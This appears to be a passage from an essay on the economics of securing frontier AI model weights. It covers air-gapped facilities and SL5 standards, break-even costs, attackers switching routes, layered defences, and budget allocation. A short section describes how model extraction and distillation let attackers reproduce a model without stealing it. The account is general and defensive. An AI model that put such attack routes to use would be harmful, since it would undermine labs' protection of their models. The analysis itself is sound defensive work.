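| Software | Fixed near the weights, flexible elsewhere | Flexible | Fixed |

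The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson divides a data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management. The zones help a lab decide where to put barriers, but they are not a plan for isolation. The draft leaves out the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff, which are most of what a SCIF is meant to protect.

The isolated network in the SL5 draft can connect several sites, including offices, through encrypted links. Each link has two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Enclave traffic between buildings runs through protected cables. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that long-distance links can withstand attacks by a leading state.

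They therefore forbid direct network links between weight enclaves at different sites. This would make it hard to train one model across several data centres, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the weights. The draft mentions daily exchanges on encrypted drives as one speculative option, but says training across sites may be infeasible. A lab that can't get enough electricity at a single site would then have to train a smaller model.

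RAND (2024) judged SL5 out of reach, but its 2026 report states that operators can build SL5 inference centres today with proven technologies. The two claims are compatible because the 2026 design does much less than a normal data centre. Nevo wrote that no existing facility or plan could both "fully utilize and defend" frontier systems against the strongest states, and RAND gives up full use in its inference centre design.

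- **Connectivity.** The model can't freely search the web or use outside tools, and many AI agents depend on both.
- **Flexible software.** RAND wants only the features the centre needs, with mathematical proofs that the most critical parts do what their designers intended. Any change could invalidate a proof, so the centre misses many of the speed gains that other operators get from new software.
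- **Physical access.** Few people may enter, so repairs take longer and the centre needs more spare parts.

"Can be built" is still an engineering judgement, since RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step. It also seems more optimistic than the SL5 draft, which says that commercial accelerators lack necessary features that take years to develop. Fixed software and restricted physical access may explain some of the difference, because they make it harder to exploit weaknesses in a chip. But they don't help if someone tampered with the chip before delivery.

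The SL5 Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and be able to activate it within six months. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the task force's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that on the current path SL5 will probably arrive only after AI has begun to automate AI research.

### Where isolation pays

The next table shows the total costs for three uses, again based on an assumed loss of $100 million from a theft. For training, the total of about $62 million consists of $5 million for the building, $5 million for guards and custodians, $27.6 million for researchers' lost time, and $24.7 million for idle chips.

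| Use | Assumption | Extra cost per year | Cut in yearly risk needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storing unused copies | A 500-square-foot vault, two custodians for ten hours a week | $250,000 | 0.25 points |
| Serving selected customers | The room priced above, plus $100 million of chips that stand half idle | $18 million | 18 points |
| Training | A $1 billion cluster and 300 researchers | $62 million | 62 points |

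Storage is the clearest case for air-gapping. A lab needs backups, and it may have finished models that it doesn't want to release yet. Nobody works with these copies every day, so isolating them barely reduces productivity. An air-gapped vault would be worthwhile for most labs that expect attacks from OC3 or above. A smaller lab could get much of the benefit from encrypted drives in a good safe.

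**Serving selected customers** makes sense if the customers pay for it. Much of the $18 million pays for spare capacity, because the lab can't lend isolated chips to other users at quiet times. RAND recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Such customers may want isolation to keep a cloud provider from seeing their questions. Partly for this reason, *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) recommends air-gapped AI to defence organisations, research laboratories and critical infrastructure.

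Isolating **training** is much harder to justify. In 2024, RAND's experts gave OC4 attackers a better than 80% chance of finding and using a zero-day against an average company, but only a 20–40% chance of getting digital access to an air-gapped network. They gave OC5 attackers a 60–80% chance of that access. Using the midpoints, and assuming that any attacker who gets in completes the theft, an air gap cuts the risk from one attempt a year by 60 points for OC4 and 20 points for OC5. Isolated training would break even if a theft caused a loss of about $100 million for OC4 or $310 million for OC5.

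The real thresholds are probably several times higher, because a thief on a connected network needs more than one successful step, which puts the starting risk below 90%, and because an air gap doesn't stop a bribed employee. Shielding, guards and vetted staff should make the gap harder to cross than the experts assumed, though. A loss in the billions would justify isolated training under most assumptions, but much of that loss may fall on the public. Nevo likewise argues that companies bear only a fraction of the harm and won't invest enough on their own.

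A public service can't be air-gapped, which limits what isolation elsewhere can achieve. If a model's copies on connected servers have a 5% yearly chance of theft, the total risk for that model can't fall below 5%, however well the lab protects its other copies. Isolated training is therefore most useful for models the lab doesn't sell, or during the months before a release.

A lab also can't safely wait until a model turns out to be dangerous before isolating it. Nevo suggests using small prototype centres as emergency shelters for models that prove critical after training. That would prevent later thefts, but a state that had already broken into the training cluster and copied the model would still have it. A lab that expects its next model to be worth that much protection has to isolate the training run from the start.

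## Where attackers switch routes and extra spending stops paying

The break-even figures for single controls were mostly calculated for an attacker who keeps to the route the control blocks, but real attackers can switch routes. Suppose a thief can steal a lab's weights through a software flaw (30% chance of success), an insider (20%) or a physical break-in (10%). The lab then improves its software security until that route works only 5% of the time. This removes 25 percentage points of risk from a thief who can only exploit software. A thief who can use any route turns to the insider instead, so their best chance drops only from 30% to 20%. The money spent reducing the software route from 20% to 5% gives no protection against this second thief.

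The general rule is to **spend on the attacker's best route until another becomes better, then switch to that one**. Each further percentage-point reduction costs more, even if every control works as well as before, because more routes need work. Going from 30% to 20% takes work on one route, from 20% to 10% on two, and below 10% on all three.

Some thieves will try all three routes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds falls 18 points, from 50% to 32%. Most attackers are probably somewhere between these cases, because a failed attempt on one route can alert the lab before the attacker tries the next.

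RAND also says that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. A route is more than a single flaw, so fixing one bug in an exposed server may leave the attacker's chance of success on that route almost unchanged. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and that finding a bug there is a detail.

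The theory goes back to Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which explains that a system's reliability can depend on the sum of people's efforts (total effort), the smallest effort (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). In a lab, how fast engineers work through a list of flaws depends on their total effort, whether a phishing email succeeds depends on the least careful employee, and whether anyone notices an intruder depends on the most alert analyst.

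Varian is mainly concerned with free riding, where people do too little because they make the effort themselves but everyone shares the benefit. In the weakest-link case, a research team gains nothing by being more careful than the sloppiest team with the same access. That is a good argument for compulsory minimum rules across a lab, even if some teams would do more on their own.

### When it makes sense to wait for an attack

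The rule assumes that the lab knows which route is best for the attacker, but often it doesn't. Böhme and Moore (2010) study this problem in a model called the iterated weakest link. A defender owns an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible attacks, each of which would cost the defender $25,000. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000 and each further one $1,000 more than the last, but the true costs may differ. In every round, the defender decides which defences to buy. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest attack still open if it is profitable.

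The table compares a defender who must buy all defences at the start with one who can add more after seeing attacks. The return is the percentage gain on security spending.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Buys once: defences, rounds with an attack, return | Can add later: initial defences, rounds with an attack, return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (0) | 11, 0%, 51.5% | 11, 0%, 51.5% |
| Moderate (1) | 12, 2.4%, 31.2% | 9, 6.1%, 52.8% |
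| High (4) | 0, 100%, none | 7, 15.7%, 35.2% |
| Very high (8) | 0, 100%, none | 3, 32.7%, 18.9% |

Without uncertainty, both defenders stop at 11 defences, because the next attack would cost $26,000 to mount and only $25,000 is at stake. With moderate uncertainty, the defender who can wait buys fewer defences and suffers more attacks, but gets a better return by not spending money to block attacks that would never have come. With high uncertainty, the defender who can buy only once buys no defences at all. Böhme and Moore conclude that some break-ins are a side effect of sensible spending rather than a sign of negligence.

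Waiting works here because the defender learns from each attack and loses only 2.5% of the asset to it. Stolen weights can't be recovered, so a lab may lose nearly everything it wanted to protect in the first theft. In the moderate case, waiting leads to 3.7 more attacks per hundred rounds. At $25,000 per attack, that adds about $900 to the expected loss per round, but at $100 million per attack it would add $3.7 million. A defender with that much to lose would buy more protection at the start, so these attack rates wouldn't persist, but that is a reason not to wait. The lab may also learn nothing from the theft because it never notices it.

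Böhme and Moore note that their model counts only the defender's own costs. Including harm to the public would strengthen the case for early spending. They add that when defences need a large initial investment, moderate uncertainty makes it rational to buy more of them in advance. Waiting is still reasonable for losses a lab can absorb, such as small invoice frauds.

A lab can also pay to learn about its weak points before anyone attacks. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds this option to the iterated weakest link model, treating secure software engineering as an investment that reduces the defender's uncertainty about flaws and raises the attacker's costs. Hiring a team to attempt a break-in should have a similar effect. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of success by one route and 20% by another, but the lab doesn't know which is which and can afford to fix only one. If the lab guesses,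 the attacker's chance is 20% when the guess is right and 30% when it is wrong, or 25% on average. A test that always identified the 30% route would lower this to 20%. With a $100 million loss, those five points are worth $5 million, far more than most tests cost.

RAND asks for outside penetration tests from SL2 upwards. At SL4 it also asks for automated and manual attempts to steal the lab's own weights. These attempts are especially useful because they test every step of getting the weights out, including by routes the security team had not thought of.

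### Layers that fail together

A thief needs only one route but has to get past every layer of security on it. If the thief has a 30% chance of getting past each layer and the layers are independent, the chance of getting past all *n* of them is 0.3ⁿ. With RAND's two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, that chance is 9%, 0.8% and less than 0.01%, respectively.

If there is a probability *s* that a single flaw can open every layer, the thief's chance of success becomes *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.3ⁿ.

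| Layers | No shared flaw | 1% chance of a shared flaw | 5% chance of a shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9% | 9.9% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Beyond about four layers, making the layers more independent protects far more than adding layers. With a 5% chance of a shared flaw, going from four layers to eight lowers the attacker's chance of success by less than one percentage point. Keeping four layers and cutting the chance of a shared flaw to 1% lowers it by four points. The number of layers still matters when there are few of them, since two layers with a 1% chance of a shared flaw protect less than four with a 5% chance.

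RAND specifies that the layers must be independent, so the objection applies less to its benchmark than to a lab that just counts security products. A firewall, an EDR product and a cap on outgoing data amount to little more than one layer if the same administrator account can switch them all off. A shared operating system, build server or supplier can undermine several layers in the same way. The security team can find these connections with some staff time and no new product by checking, for each account, supplier and person, how many layers would fail if an attacker controlled it. Giving two layers separate administrators and logins may improve security more than buying a fifth layer.

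An unprotected extra copy of the weights is an even simpler shared flaw, because a thief who takes it bypasses every layer of security.

*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding redundancy can also make a system less reliable, because each person relies on the others to do the work. A reviewer who catches 70% of malicious code changes misses 30%, and two equally careful reviewers working independently would miss 9%. But if each relaxes and catches only 40%, together they miss 36%, more than the single careful reviewer. The pair does better than that reviewer only if each catches more than about 45%. A lab that requires two approvals should therefore check occasionally that both people are reading the changes, for example by planting errors.

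A security layer protects only the route it is on, so four good layers against software attacks do not change the insider's 20% chance in the first example.

### Evidence that attackers switch

The classic evidence comes from airport security. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (2013, first printed in 1993), Enders and Sandler tested the effects of six policies using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, there were fewer skyjackings and incidents involving diplomats, but more kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers barricaded themselves with hostages.

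According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an earlier study of American airports found far fewer hijackings in the three years after metal detectors arrived in 1973. Enders's later analysis found that kidnappings and other complex operations replaced the hijackings one for one, so the total number of terrorist incidents didn't change. Counting only hijackings would have made the detectors look very successful.

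The evidence for one-for-one replacement is limited. A systematic review of counter-terrorism research, as summarised by Public Safety Canada, agreed that metal detectors reduce hijackings but said only that there "may" be displacement to other attacks. It also found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure. Enders and Sandler themselves found complements as well as substitutes, meaning that some kinds of attack rise and fall together. Some security controls also hinder several kinds of attack at once. For example, restricted interfaces hinder both insiders and gangs that steal insiders' logins.

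Payment card fraud is a closer parallel to computer crime. When British banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs, fraud in shops declined, but criminals began using cloned cards to withdraw money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud in purchases made without a physical card, such as online orders, also rose much more than the banks had forecast. Böhme and Moore note that the banks had correctly predicted the fall in losses from lost and stolen cards within Britain. The banks underestimated how quickly fraudsters would adapt. Some of the rise in online fraud would have happened anyway because people were buying more online, but that doesn't explain the withdrawals from foreign cash machines.

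Recent data on company break-ins fit the same pattern. As MFA spread, phone calls to help desks overtook phishing emails in Google's investigations, and software flaws overtook stolen credentials in Verizon's. These figures are weaker evidence of switching because they are shares of all break-ins. Email phishing's share can fall because other attacks grow, even if no phisher has switched.

None of these studies measures theft of model weights, but they make it unsafe to assume that a blocked attacker gives up. The fall in one kind of attack is an upper estimate of a control's overall effect, unless the control also hinders the alternatives.

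### Another victim or another route

Criminals who only want money often switch victims. Those who run networks of hijacked computers concentrate on the most careless internet providers, and Böhme and Moore report that they move on only when a provider cleans up or shuts down. They can usually find another weak target, because security investment varies enormously between internet users, as *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) points out. A lab can therefore deter most of these criminals by becoming a harder target than others, even if it is not secure in absolute terms. The public benefits much less, because the criminals attack someone else instead.

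The possibility of deterring an attacker altogether also changes how much a firm should spend. The Gordon–Loeb model, a standard tool for calculating the best security budget, includes only the defender's decision. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also makes choices. The defender's best investment is then generally substantially higher, and it can jump suddenly as the system's initial vulnerability changes.

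In a much simpler example, an ordinary firm loses $1 million if a gang breaks in. The gang starts with a 20% chance of succeeding, and each $30,000 the firm spends on security halves that chance.

| Step | Saved if the gang keeps attacking | Saved if the gang quits below 3.3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% to 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 10% to 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 5% to 2.5% | $25,000 | $50,000 |
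| 2.5% to 1.25% | $12,500 | $0 |

If the gang always keeps attacking, the firm should stop after spending $60,000, because the third step saves less than it costs. If the gang gives up when attacks become unprofitable, the third step removes all the remaining risk, so the firm should spend $90,000 and would gain nothing from a fourth step.

A lab gets no such bonus against a state that wants its model in particular, because the state would quit only at a success rate far lower than the lab can expect to reach. The state looks for another route into the same lab instead. It can switch victims, as a criminal does, only if any frontier model will do. Suppose such a state has a 30%, 20% and 10% chance of stealing a model from each of three labs. If the weakest lab cuts its figure to 5%, it lowers its own risk by up to 25 points, but the state still has a 20% chance of getting a frontier model.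 The state's chance then depends on whichever lab is weakest, and every lab has a reason to let the others pay for security. This is Varian's free-rider problem again, and a good argument for a common minimum standard.

### Getting the model without stealing the weights

An attacker who finds every route to the weights too difficult can try to reproduce the model instead. RAND lists two such methods among its attack vectors. In model extraction, the attacker works out some or all of the weights from the model's answers to carefully chosen questions. In distillation, the attacker uses the answers to train another model to behave similarly.

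Air gaps, vetting and confidential computing do nothing against distillation, because the attacker uses the model as a customer would. Even usage limits may not help much. Under RAND's example limit of 100 tokens per second per login, one account can collect 259 million tokens in 30 days, about as much text as 1,900 long books. That is probably plenty for imitating a narrow skill.

An attacker can collect a model's answers and train a copy on them, which is called distillation. At SL3, RAND wants labs to look for this collection across all of a user's sessions and across many users at once, and to block answers or suspend accounts when they find it. A patient attacker can spread the questions over more accounts to look less unusual. The attacker still needs chips and a model to train, though, and the copy may be worse than the original. RAND's experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific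 attacks was very uncertain, so it is hard to say how well distillation can replace theft.

The remaining option is to build an equivalent AI model from scratch. In Sytsma's theoretical model (*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, RAND, 2026), the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once a developer has demonstrated it, as chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Each actor compares that cost with what the capability is worth to them, so more actors find reproducing it worthwhile as the cost falls. Controls can therefore weaken without any change in policy.

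The next table illustrates this idea with invented numbers. It assumes that an equivalent model costs $200 million to build today, and shows how long it takes until building one is worthwhile. Historically, the computation a language model needs to reach a given performance has halved every eight months. The last column assumes that the total cost falls twice as fast.

| Value of the capability to the actor | Cost halves every 8 months | Cost halves every 4 months |
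| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | 8 months | 4 months |
| $50 million | 16 months | 8 months |
| $12.5 million | 32 months | 16 months |

Even a perfect defence against theft would therefore hold back the $50 million actor for only 16 months, or eight if costs fall faster. Doubling the cost of building, for example by restricting chip exports, adds only the time it takes for that cost to halve. Sytsma likewise concludes that such measures provide only temporary containment.

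Controls that take a long time to install therefore lose much of their value. If a secure facility takes a year to finish and the lab starts when it announces the model, the facility protects the weights for only the last four of the 16 months. If costs halve every four months, the period ends before the facility opens. A lab that wants this kind of protection has to start well before the model exists. RAND normally recommends finishing one security level before paying for the next, but makes an exception for measures that take too long to install.

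Cheaper replication also limits what a thief should be willing to pay. A state that can build the model for $50 million shouldn't pay more than $1 million for a 2% chance of stealing it, unless theft would save important time. Old models therefore need less protection than new ones, although they don't become less dangerous just because more people have them. Sytsma suggests using the time gained to control whatever else an attacker needs to turn the capability into harm. For a biological weapon, that might be laboratory materials, which could stay scarce long after the models have spread.

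### Ten million dollars over four controls

This example applies the rule to a yearly budget of $10 million, and all of its inputs are assumptions. Each control protects one route, the attacker makes one attempt a year on its best route, and a theft costs $100 million. Each $1 million spent on a control halves a criminal's chance of success on the route it protects, but cuts a state's chance by only a quarter.

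| Control | Route it protects | Criminal's starting chance | State's starting chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Login security | Stolen passwords, help-desk resets | 40% | 60% |
| Patching and removal | Software flaws | 30% | 80% |
| Insider measures | Employees with access | 8% | 50% |
| Physical security | Break-ins, planted devices | 1% | 30% |

The lab spends one million at a time, always on the route where the attacker currently has the best chance of success. The percentages show the attacker's highest chance on any route after each step.

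| Million | Against a criminal | Best chance left | Against a state | Best chance left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | Logins | 30% | Software | 60% |
| 2nd | Software | 20% | Software | 60% |
| 3rd | Logins | 15% | Logins | 50% |
| 4th | Software | 10% | Insiders | 45% |
| 5th | Logins | 8% | Software | 45% |
| 6th | Insiders | 7.5% | Logins | 37.5% |
| 7th | Software | 5% | Insiders | 34% |
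| 8th | Logins | 4% | Software | 34% |
| 9th | Insiders | 3.8% | Logins | 30% |
| 10th | Software | 2.5% | Physical | 28% |

Against the **criminal**, the lab puts $4 million each into logins and software, $2 million into insider measures and nothing into physical security. How much of this spending is worthwhile depends on what the criminal wants. If other firms offer a 20% chance of a similar ransom, the gang has a reason to switch to them after the lab spends its third million. The other $7 million adds almost nothing against that gang as long as those firms remain easy targets. A gang that wants this lab's data in particular keeps trying until the lab spends its tenth million, when the gang's chance of success falls below 3.3% and it gives up.

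Against the **state**, the split is $4 million for software, $3 million for logins, $2 million for insider measures and $1 million for physical security. The second, fifth and eighth millions don't lower the state's best chance of success. Each lowers its chance on one of two equally good routes, so its best chance falls only when the lab also spends on the other. A manager who judged every purchase separately would stop after the first million and leave the state with a 60% chance.

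Spending the full $10 million cuts the state's chance of success on its best route from 80% to 28%, which avoids $52 million of expected loss. If the state tries every route once, its chance of succeeding at least once falls only from 97% to 69%, which avoids $28 million. The best split of the money is the same in both cases.

Spending against the state stops paying when a round of improvements costs more than it saves. Once all four routes give the state about the same chance of success, cutting that chance by a quarter on every route costs $4 million. With a $100 million loss, that is worthwhile only while the state's chance is above 16% (0.25 × 16% × $100 million = $4 million), a level the lab would reach after spending roughly another $8 million. With a $1 billion loss, the threshold would be 1.6%. But if there is a 5% chance that one flaw opens all four routes, improving them separately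 can't bring the state's chance below 5%, so the lab should look for that flaw first.

A control that covers several routes avoids much of this problem. A cap on outgoing data might cut the state's chance by a quarter on the three routes other than physical entry, where a thief can carry out a drive. The cap would cost $1.1 million a year, based on the earlier estimate for output limits, and would lower the state's best chance from 80% to 60%, just as the first million spent on software does. It would also reduce the state's chances on the login and insider routes, which the state would try next, so it is the better first purchase in this example.
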